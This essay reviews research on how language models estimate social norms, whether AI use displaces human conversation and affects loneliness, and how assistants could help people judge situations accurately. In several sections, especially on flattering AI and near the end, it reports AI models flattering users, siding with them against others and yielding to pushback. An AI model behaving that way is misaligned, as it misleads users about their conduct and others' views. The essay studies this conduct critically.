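People rarely state norms outright, and they learn many of them by hearing others approve or disapprove of somebody, who is often not in the room. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, so it punishes nobody, but it influences the friend's idea of how a prime minister should behave. Similarly,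 a new employee who hears a complaint about a man who microwaves fish learns that people in the office object to it, and also that they complain behind each other's backs.

This way of learning fails when people keep their real opinions to themselves. In the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance, published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked university students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. Students tended to rate themselves as less comfortable than the average student. If their estimates had been accurate, the two sets of answers would have had the same average. Each student probably saw others drinking cheerfully, kept quiet about any doubts, and so helped give everyone else the same false impression.

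The misjudgement is common. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes research with more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities, most of whom overestimated how much their peers drank. Michael Haines, one of the researchers, said that students judge by the few drinkers who are most visible. Perkins (2002) adds that students overestimate how permissive their peers are even where problem drinking is fairly common, and that this mistaken belief encourages people to drink.

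Talking can also correct the misunderstanding if people discuss it directly. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) assigned 143 new students to discuss either this misunderstanding or how to make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misunderstanding reported drinking less than the others. But whoever started that discussion had to know what students privately thought. A student who asked more friends would have heard more of the same public opinion. An accurate outside estimate of private opinion would therefore be very useful, and a language model might be able to provide one.

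### Predicting the average judgement

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models estimate what people find appropriate. The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, giving 555 scenarios. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

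The researchers scored each model by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true averages. They scored each person the same way, using that person's own ratings. Models could answer with decimals while people had to use whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' answers to make the comparison fairer.

| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat | People it beat after rounding |
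|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These results are impressive, but the models estimated an average, while the people said how appropriate they themselves thought each behaviour was. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would score badly even if they know that most passengers object to it. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is probably true of fighting at a job interview, but it is less convincing for drinking on campus, where students' own opinions differed from their estimates of other people's.

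A 2026 preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, deals with this objection. It used the same 555 scenarios but asked 320 people to estimate what the population thought, as the models had to. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be either right or wrong, even though they were asked for an average. So if the employee wants to know what Americans in general think of crying at work or arguing in a lift, a good model is likely to be a better guide than a randomly chosen friend.

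### Why shared errors matter

The models misjudged some behaviors. People gave reading in church an average of 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.4. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest this may come from films and novels. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema between 1 and 2, while people gave it 4. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but during a film it is more considerate than speaking normally.

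When one model's estimate for a scenario was too high or too low, the other models tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. A little of this correlation comes from chance error in the human averages, each based on a few dozen people, which makes every model look wrong in the same direction. That error is small compared with the models' errors, though, and a rough calculation suggests it accounts for a correlation of only about 0.1.

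Correlated errors limit what anyone can gain from a second opinion. If *n* estimators make errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, then averaging their estimates multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Averaging the judgments of four people whose errors are unrelated halves the typical error, but averaging those of four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.49 reduces it by only about 21%. Adding more models of the same kind could never reduce it by more than 30%, while averaging the judgments of 100 independent people would reduce it by 90%.

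In the preprint with 320 estimators, combining the models' estimates barely improved them, because the models made similar errors. Individual people were much less accurate than the models, but their errors varied more, so combining their estimates improved them dramatically. Combining people and models worked best, because the two groups make different mistakes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) reports that polling several models is also a poor substitute for checking the answer to a factual question. If an employee asks three different assistants about the group chat and they all agree, that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

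Shared errors also make it harder for people to correct one another, because colleagues who consulted the same assistant are less likely to disagree about the questions it gets wrong. A friend who seems to confirm the employee's view may be repeating the same assistant's answer.

If an AI is wrong about what people find acceptable, millions of users could act on the same mistake, and their behaviour could gradually make the mistaken belief true. For example, if enough couples believe that nobody minds kissing at the cinema, other people may get used to it. Pires (2025) studied a related effect on cooperation and found that models judge people's conduct differently enough to change how common cooperation becomes in a population that adopts their judgements. Prompts could shift those judgements, so a company's instructions to its model could influence the norms of many users at once.

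### Predicting how people will react

Someone can know that colleagues would disapprove of a message without knowing what they would do about it. Rai and colleagues studied expected reactions using 450 descriptions of people breaking everyday norms. They asked 871 Americans how various onlookers would and should react, and put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

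People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship, which makes sense because close friends and family can confront someone in ways that strangers can't. Direct confrontation made up 35% of the reactions expected from close friends and family, 12.5% from coworkers and acquaintances, and 8% from strangers. Doing nothing made up 22%, 38% and 60%, respectively.

The models predicted gossip and confrontation where people expected restraint, although the larger commercial models did predict that strangers would often do nothing. When asked what onlookers should do, the models chose gossip less and verbal confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint. People also expected close friends and relatives to feel some shame or guilt themselves, which the models largely failed to predict. These feelings can lead to gentler reactions, such as speaking privately or helping to make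 amends.

The comparison is with how people expected onlookers to react, not with how onlookers did react. People often overestimate how severely others will react, so real reactions may be even milder. Scenarios had as few as three human raters each, so the results for any single scenario are unreliable.

Rai and colleagues suspect that training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday tolerance. People rarely post about a coworker who said something tactless and was forgiven. If so, the models make much the same mistake as the students who judged their campus by its most visible drinkers. Rai and colleagues warn of "AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance", in which people who rely on such predictions come to believe that their communities are more punitive than they are. The employee might then say nothing to the colleagues for fear of an unlikely reaction.

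### Predicting disapproval and mentioning it

In these studies, researchers asked the models directly what other people think, and Strimling and colleagues told them to reply with only a number. The employee is more likely to describe the lunch, paste in a draft of the message and ask whether it sounds all right. A model that could predict that many people would disapprove of the message may still answer that the employee's frustration is understandable and offer a slightly smoother version.

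The finding that models often cleared users whom Reddit's top comment had blamed could therefore have two causes. The models may have failed to predict what readers would think, or they may have predicted it and reassured the user anyway. Researchers could separate these by asking a model to predict readers' judgment in one chat and to respond to the user in another. If the model estimates that 80% of readers would blame the user but tells the user they did nothing wrong, better knowledge of norms won't solve the problem.

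In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, a comment on Strimling and colleagues' work, Haggstrom (2025) similarly distinguishes between knowing norms and being inclined to follow them. Haggstrom quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares ethics tests for AI to the examinations in imperial China that required essays on Confucianism. The essays showed who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but not who would govern well.

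A model can have a good reason not to side with a cultural norm. *Whose Norms?*, by Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, tests what models advise when a norm conflicts with what the user wants. In one scenario, a guest in Japan would rather keep their shoes on in a host's home, where the norm is to take them off. Whichever the model advises, the guest needs to know what the host expects. An assistant that supports the guest's preference harms their norm calibration only if it doesn't tell them this.

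A model could also make both mistakes in one conversation, approving of the employee's message too readily and predicting too much hostility from the colleagues. These errors would not cancel out, because the employee would come away thinking that the message was fair and that the colleagues would punish someone for it.

### What an average leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate model improves people's norm calibration only if they ask about the norm, get a straight answer and believe it. None of these studies measured whether people's own estimates improved after they consulted a model. Researchers could test this in a workplace or student residence by privately surveying what everyone there finds acceptable, then asking people to estimate the survey results before and after talking to an assistant, a friend or nobody.

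The employee also needs to know what a few particular colleagues think, not what the American public thinks. Suppose that in an office of twelve, six people rate pointed messages in the group chat at 9 and six rate them at 1. The average is 5, a rating nobody gave. If the four colleagues all chose 1, even a perfect estimate of the average would mislead the employee. Small groups also have customs that no outsider could predict. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes norms among strangers, which a whole society shares, from what is appropriate among friends and family, which depends on their history together. For example, friends who take turns paying for dinner know whose turn it is. Similarly, four colleagues who have had lunch together every Tuesday for six years may not think of it as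 an event that requires an invitation.

Differences between countries may be less of a problem than they seem, at least for ordinary behaviour. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Societies differed relatively little, and people largely agreed on which behaviours were more acceptable than others. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty than on loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but stricter about behaviour that is inconsiderate in a particular setting. Strimling and colleagues tested the models only on American norms, so it is unclear how well the models would capture these differences.

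Norms also change after a model's training ends. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a survey from about twenty years earlier, using average ratings from 22 societies on a six-point scale. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, by an average of 0.56 points, and listening to music on headphones had risen by 0.48. Flirting had become less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31. Even the change for crying was only about 0.03 points a year, so a model whose training data ended a year or two ago should not be far off for that reason alone. A more likely problem is that the training data include decades of older writing, from when people were less accepting of crying at work and more accepting of flirting.

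Some norms change much faster. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of it. A model trained shortly before such a switch would give an out-of-date answer, probably without expressing doubt. Such errors seem most likely for new behaviour, such as sending a colleague an apology that an AI wrote.

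### Do people follow norms by completing patterns too?

Leibo and colleagues argue that people, like language models, mostly follow norms by completing patterns. On their theory, people recognise what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, and then do what such a person does there. They don't usually compare the consequences of their options, although they can learn to where that is the expected way to decide. If Leibo and colleagues are right, this weakens the objection that a language model only continues patterns in text, whereas people understand why a message is hurtful.

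Leibo and colleagues model a person as a language model combined with a store of memories. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she most likely eats the banana instead. If the table holds an apple and a plate, she doesn't need a stored memory to know that plates aren't food, because that is general knowledge.

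They assume that adults who share a language and culture have much the same general knowledge and differ mainly in their memories. If that is right, it explains what an assistant can and can't do. Strimling and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn a culture's general knowledge of norms from text alone. But the model has no memory of this office, where Bob may have asked for the apple. The employee can describe the office, but only from their own memory.

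The theory's main support is an argument that it explains the known features of norms as well as its rivals do, with fewer assumptions. The models' success in predicting norms fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because people might reach the same judgements in another way. The objection about understanding may also matter less than it appears, because the employee wants to know how the colleagues will take the message, and an accurate prediction is useful however the assistant makes it.

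Another objection is that predicting disapproval isn't the same as expressing it. Leibo and colleagues define norms by sanctions, the approval and disapproval that a community conventionally expresses toward a behaviour. They treat a sanction as information that changes what a person is likely to do next, and even hearing about one second-hand can have this effect. On this view, an assistant's comment that most colleagues would find the message passive-aggressive could influence the employee much as gossip does.

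An assistant still says only that somebody would probably disapprove, whereas people learn from gossip that somebody did. People also learn by overhearing others being sanctioned. If a friend objects to a pointed message at a table of six, the other four learn something about such messages too, but nobody else hears an assistant's objection in a private chat. If people took most such questions to AI, they might each get good advice but have fewer chances to learn what the people around them think. No experiment described here has tested this, and it would matter most for new or changing norms, because people can't yet look them up.

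### Does AI make people more alike?

Models' answers about norms vary less than people's. Rai and colleagues found that all six models gave a narrower range of emotional intensities than the human raters, with many answers clustered around the middle. If people adopt these answers, their own views could become more uniform. This uniformity would improve norm calibration in one sense, because others' views are easier to know when everyone thinks alike. But it would also remove the independent errors that allow groups to correct themselves.

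Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether this is happening. In the experiments described earlier, people's self-descriptions and practical decisions became more alike after talking with a chatbot, but their political opinions did not. Users also adapt their wording to ChatGPT, which could make people's writing more alike, although the WildChat transcripts don't show whether it has.

These results are compatible because the same assistant can give everyone the same answer to some questions and agree with each person on others. Giving everyone the same answer should make people more similar, while agreeing with everyone preserves their differences and may widen them. An assistant gives everyone the same estimate of what Americans think about crying at work, but its opinion of the employee's message may well match the employee's own. It could therefore make people's ideas about norms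 more uniform while leaving each person more certain of having followed them. The experiments measured people after short conversations, so they can't show whether these changes fade within a week or build up over years of use.

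## Whether talking with AI changes how much people talk with each other

An employee who gets a good answer from an AI assistant may not ask anyone else. If this happens often enough, talking with AI displaces talking with people, which could weaken social calibration even if the assistant were accurate and candid.

### What people lose when a good assistant replaces a friend

Suppose an assistant's opinion were exactly as informative as the friend's in the earlier example. Its agreement would raise the employee's confidence that the colleagues meant to exclude them from 50% to 67%. Assuming, generously, that the two opinions are independent, that confidence should then rise to 80% if the friend also agrees and fall to 40% if the friend objects. Someone who asks only the assistant stays at 67% whatever the friend would have said. The assistant therefore helps people who consult it in addition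 to their friends, but not people who consult it instead of them.

Talking to the assistant instead of a friend would probably leave the employee worse off, because the friend remembers the feud at the last job and the assistant doesn't. A friend who never hears about the lunch also can't find out that the employee minds being left out, and may do the same thing.

AI can displace conversation between people even when nobody confides in it. An employee who asks an AI assistant to fix a spreadsheet doesn't ask a colleague, and so misses the small talk that might have followed. Most people use AI mainly for practical tasks, so losing these conversations could matter more than losing the ones people replace by confiding in AI.

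AI could also lead people to talk with each other more. It might save them time at work that they then spend with friends, or prepare them for conversations they would otherwise avoid. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies AI companions, notes in the newspaper To Vima that people can practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot that plays their partner. The employee could rehearse asking the colleagues about the lunch, find the right tone, and then ask them. De Freitas adds that nobody yet knows whether companion apps will isolate people in the long run.

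### Turkle and Bloom

Sherry Turkle, in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, describes a retreat from conversation that began before chatbots. She has studied people's relationships with computers at MIT since the late 1970s. In fieldwork in homes, schools and workplaces, she found that people turned to texting largely to avoid the stress of talking face to face. She thinks AI attracts them for the same reason, and goes further than texting by removing the other person. A chatbot has nothing at stake in a conversation and no life for the user to be part of. Like Perry, she values friction, because we learn to understand people who differ from us by dealing with them.

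She acknowledges AI's appeal. When she demonstrated ChatGPT at a college reunion and warned her classmates about it, several asked her to put it on their phones. She also doesn't think the retreat is inevitable, and she recommends simple remedies such as family dinners and rooms without phones. Her fieldwork was mostly about texting and social media, so it is better evidence for why people might prefer AI than for whether AI has reduced how much they talk with each other.

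In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom is more hopeful about chatbots for people who have nobody to talk to. He imagines an 80-year-old with dementia who gets no family visits and would be happier with a chatbot that listened to the same stories for hours. But he also says that people need others who disagree with them, and he worries that flattering chatbots will harm the young in particular. He thinks the matter should be settled by comparing how often people become depressed or delusional after talking to a chatbot with how often they do after talking to a therapist, their mother or their best friend.

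Turkle and Bloom both value friction, so they differ mainly over what AI would replace. Turkle is thinking of people who could be talking to family or classmates, while the 80-year-old Bloom describes has no conversations to replace. Turkle would probably still object, because she thinks people who accept a performance of empathy come to expect less from one another.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI displaces human contact by paying 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up all AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

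Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support (by 0.10). In daily reports, they had contact with more people, and this gap widened over the two weeks. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

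This looks like indirect displacement. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the comments mentioned asking people for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, which any break from a screen might have produced. In 42% of the comments, people reported little or no change.

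The result also counts against the idea that AI frees up time for friends. If it did, people should have seen less of their friends when they lost access to AI.

These results call for caution, partly because participants knew what they were giving up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6, which may be why 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey. The researchers also planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness, so their estimate of that effect is imprecise. Finally, they excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and those may be the people most attached to it.

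In a follow-up survey of 442 people two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also said they were using AI less, though their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference. The original drop in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how much they used it each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

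### A month of daily conversations

A French team tried adding AI instead of removing it. Louis Fréget, Ariell Reshef and Claudia Senik set out two opposite predictions in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), before the main experiment. People might engage more with friends and family if AI helped them cope, but they would eat more meals alone and meet people less if it became a comfortable alternative to friends and family.

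The results of *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026) fit the second prediction. The researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that people rated the conversations as pleasant. Yet by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more prone to depressive feelings than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

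The American and French experiments changed AI use in opposite directions, and both found more human contact where there was less AI use. Together they are better evidence for displacement than either would be alone. The effects may still be small. The French team planned a trial large enough to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a result could be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice.

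The cause of the increased loneliness is also uncertain. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, making someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. The researchers did not see the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they talked with AI. Dwelling on personal problems every day for a month might make people lonelier with or without AI. A third group that kept a diary would have helped separate the two explanations.

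*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, describes a smaller trial that did include writing. Each of the 296 first-semester students had one daily task for two weeks: texting another new student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam eased loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

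Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return when their partner was a person. The researchers suggest that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else. A fellow student can also help with calibration by describing their own experience of university, which Sam doesn't have. One honest text about a hard first term can correct the impression that everyone else is enjoying it.

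The UBC researchers stress that the chatbot didn't make anyone lonelier. This doesn't contradict the French result, since a trial with about 100 people per group could easily miss an effect that a study of 12,365 people would detect.

### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

People may also come to value human conversation less even if they have just as much of it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of this with 3,075 people. The studies compared a version of GPT-4o that affirmed users' views with a neutral version that presented several perspectives. Some also included a version that challenged the user.

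In one study, 592 people described a personal situation, named someone they would normally discuss it with, and then discussed it with an AI. Those who used a flattering version of the AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26 standard deviations). Someone who feels this way may never raise the situation with the person they named.

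The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI used either a flattering or a neutral version and had 12 conversations with it. The topics were chosen to involve something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering version than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering version were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they didn't spend detectably less time with other people.

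The likely reason is that people began comparing their friends with an AI that made understanding look easy. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points among users of the flattering version. Resentment is a less likely explanation, because in a separate study of 1,099 people, flattering AI did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more than neutral AI did. The comparison explanation differs from Turkle's worry that people will come to expect less from one another.

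These comparisons show the effect of adding flattery to AI conversation, not the effect of AI conversation itself. They also go beyond earlier experiments, which had shown only that people prefer approval to disapproval. In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. So people who can choose their assistant's style will often choose the one that makes human company seem less satisfying.

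### Why some trials find that AI relieves loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence on the other side. In one experiment, a single session with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos did. In a second experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week, for 15 minutes at a time according to Knowledge at Wharton, and the conversations kept reducing their loneliness. A companion that made people feel heard helped more than an assistant that was useful but showed no empathy.

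In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of how connected people feel to others and how pleased they are with their relationships.

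In a third trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. An early analysis found slight differences between these conditions after adjusting for how long people talked, but the revised paper reports no significant effect of the assigned condition.

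| What people did | Length | Compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up AI assistants | 14 days | Giving them up for one day | Lower |
| Had daily personal conversations with AI | 28 days | Carrying on as usual | Higher |
| Texted a supportive chatbot | 14 days | Writing a sentence in a journal | No difference |
| Chatted with Replika | 21 days | Playing word games | No significant difference |
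| Talked to an AI companion | 7 days | A control group | Lower after the conversations |
| Used ChatGPT by voice or text | 28 days | One another | No significant difference |

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured it just before and just after each conversation, while most of the longer trials measured it at the start and end of several weeks. Both results can be true. The French participants enjoyed their conversations but ended the month lonelier, and Sam improved students' moods but did not make them less lonely two weeks later. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor, accurately described De Freitas and colleagues' finding to the Stanford Social Innovation Review as "momentary relief from loneliness".

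The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot did better than watching videos, about as well as writing in a journal, and worse over two weeks than a fellow student. It did as well as another person in a single session, but a stranger who texts every day can become an acquaintance. The UBC students paired with each other were the most likely to continue after the study ended.

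Small sample sizes explain some of the null results. Only 155 people finished the Replika trial. By a rough calculation, a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The Replika trial therefore doesn't rule out effects as small as those in the larger experiments.

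The trials also studied different people. Zhao and colleagues recruited established ChatGPT users, whose habits had already formed around AI, while the UBC trial recruited students who had just moved somewhere with many potential friends. People also respond differently to the same chatbot. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day). Yet they scored no better than others on the social health scale, so this may be another change that people feel but other measures don't detect.

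One finding from the Replika trial slightly supports the hope that AI leads people back to each other. On days 7 and 14, Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect than people who played word games, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The questions were about whether participants wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to at that moment, so Replika users might have agreed either because the app had made them more sociable or because it had left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

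### Heavy users

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent more time talking to ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, though some averaged less than two and one averaged almost 28. Because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT more, the extra use may not have caused these differences. Someone going through a divorce during the trial, for example, might have both talked to ChatGPT more and seen friends less.

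Studies that only observe people over time have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These links were weak, with standardised coefficients of around 0.15. The researchers measured chatbot use, contact and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell whether using the app reduced in-person contact or having less contact led people to use the app more.

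Using chatbots for company may well make people feel more isolated, and feeling isolated may well lead them to use chatbots more. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the only significant link was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

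People may keep returning to a chatbot for reasons other than enjoyment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model internally to make it act more or less interested in forming a relationship with the user. In the first session, people rated the versions that sought a relationship as 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

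Yet people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of this increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health. If people keep using a chatbot they enjoy less and less, they may spend less time with other people and gain little in return.

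### People with nobody else to ask

None of the larger trials focused on isolated people like Bloom's 80-year-old, for whom the benefits of AI are most plausible, so the evidence on them is thinner. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study that gave Amazon voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months.

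It fell further among those whose device could make video calls. One man used his to video-call his niece, whom he hadn't seen for a long time. The device seems to have helped him most by letting him reach another person. This is the clearest example in any of these studies of AI technology helping someone reconnect with people, though an ordinary video phone might have done the same.

Other evidence points against Bloom. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. But people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek support. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which assigned people at random, flattering AI affected people with weak social networks no more than anyone else. So it is unclear whether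 isolated people gain or lose. Their calibration may benefit even if they stay lonely, since they might otherwise hear no outside view.

### Loneliness and contact are proxies

Loneliness, the feeling of having less connection than one wants, is a poor measure of social calibration. Someone can be lonely and still know exactly where they stand with their colleagues, or be content among friends who share all their mistakes. Time spent with other people is a better measure, but it doesn't show who those people are or whether any of them disagree. For example, another evening with their like-minded discussion group would have counted as more contact for the citizens of Boulder.

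In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without AI, so the change of season could explain both results. But if AI did cause both, people would be losing corrective feedback without feeling that anything was missing.

None of these trials measured calibration itself, whether of people's confidence, their beliefs about norms or their view of their own conduct.

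Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to measuring calibration. They measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, and asked people to compare themselves with the average person. After three weeks, users of the flattering AI did not differ detectably from users of the neutral one on either measure. This is somewhat reassuring, because in earlier experiments brief political chats with a validating chatbot had made people rate themselves more highly. The effect may fade or depend on the topic. But intellectual humility is not the same as calibration, since someone can admit to being fallible and still be overconfident.

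In the next experiment in which people give up AI, researchers could test calibration directly by asking participants about their confidence and about what their friends or coworkers find acceptable. If participants saw more of each other but became no better calibrated, there would be less reason to think that displacement erodes calibration, though it would still matter for loneliness. But two weeks might be too short to tell, since people who have relied on AI for years may need longer to get back into the habit of asking each other.

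## How an assistant could support calibration

Developers can retrain an assistant, unlike the employee's friends, and they change how it replies with every new model. An assistant can help with calibration only if it would have replied differently to different facts.

### Three replies to the lunch story

Suppose the employee is still 95% sure that the colleagues left them out on purpose. They show an assistant a draft for the group chat and ask whether it is fair: "Thanks for the invite, everyone. Great to feel part of the team."

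A flattering reply might read, "What they did was hurtful, and you have every right to call it out. Your message is honest without being rude." An assistant that flatters everyone would have written this even if the colleagues had waited ten minutes by the lift, so its agreement should leave the employee's confidence unchanged at 95%, as calculated earlier. The employee learns nothing about the colleagues and may misjudge how the message will be received.

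A contrarian assistant might reply, "You're assuming the worst. They probably just forgot, and this message would make you look petty." This sounds more independent, but it is weak evidence if the assistant says it to almost everyone. Suppose it replies like this to 95% of people whose suspicions are wrong and 90% of people whose suspicions are right. The objection then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so the employee's confidence should fall only from 95% to 94.7%. If the employee gave it the same weight as the friend's objection, their confidence would fall too far, to 86%.

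A calibrating reply might be: "I'm sorry, being left out feels awful. I can't tell from this whether they meant it. Did they know you were free? I'd lean towards an oversight if you'd turned down the last few invitations, and towards it being deliberate if they'd told you lunch was cancelled. Either way, many people would read the message as sarcastic. Is there one of the four you could ask?"

This reply asks questions without judging the colleagues, so only the answers should change the employee's confidence that they were left out on purpose. Suppose that colleagues know the person is free in 90% of deliberate exclusions and 30% of accidental ones. If the employee realises that they never told anyone they were free, their confidence should fall from 95% to 73%. If the colleagues did know, it should rise to 98%. These percentages are also invented, but they show how the employee's confidence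 can rise or fall depending on what happened.

Developers could adopt each part of the calibrating reply separately. Researchers have tested some parts on models, but there is much less evidence about how they affect people's judgment.

### Asking about the other side

Asking what the colleagues knew is a mild form of corrective feedback. It also helps the assistant avoid siding with the user. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%), which they did most often in conversations about relationships.

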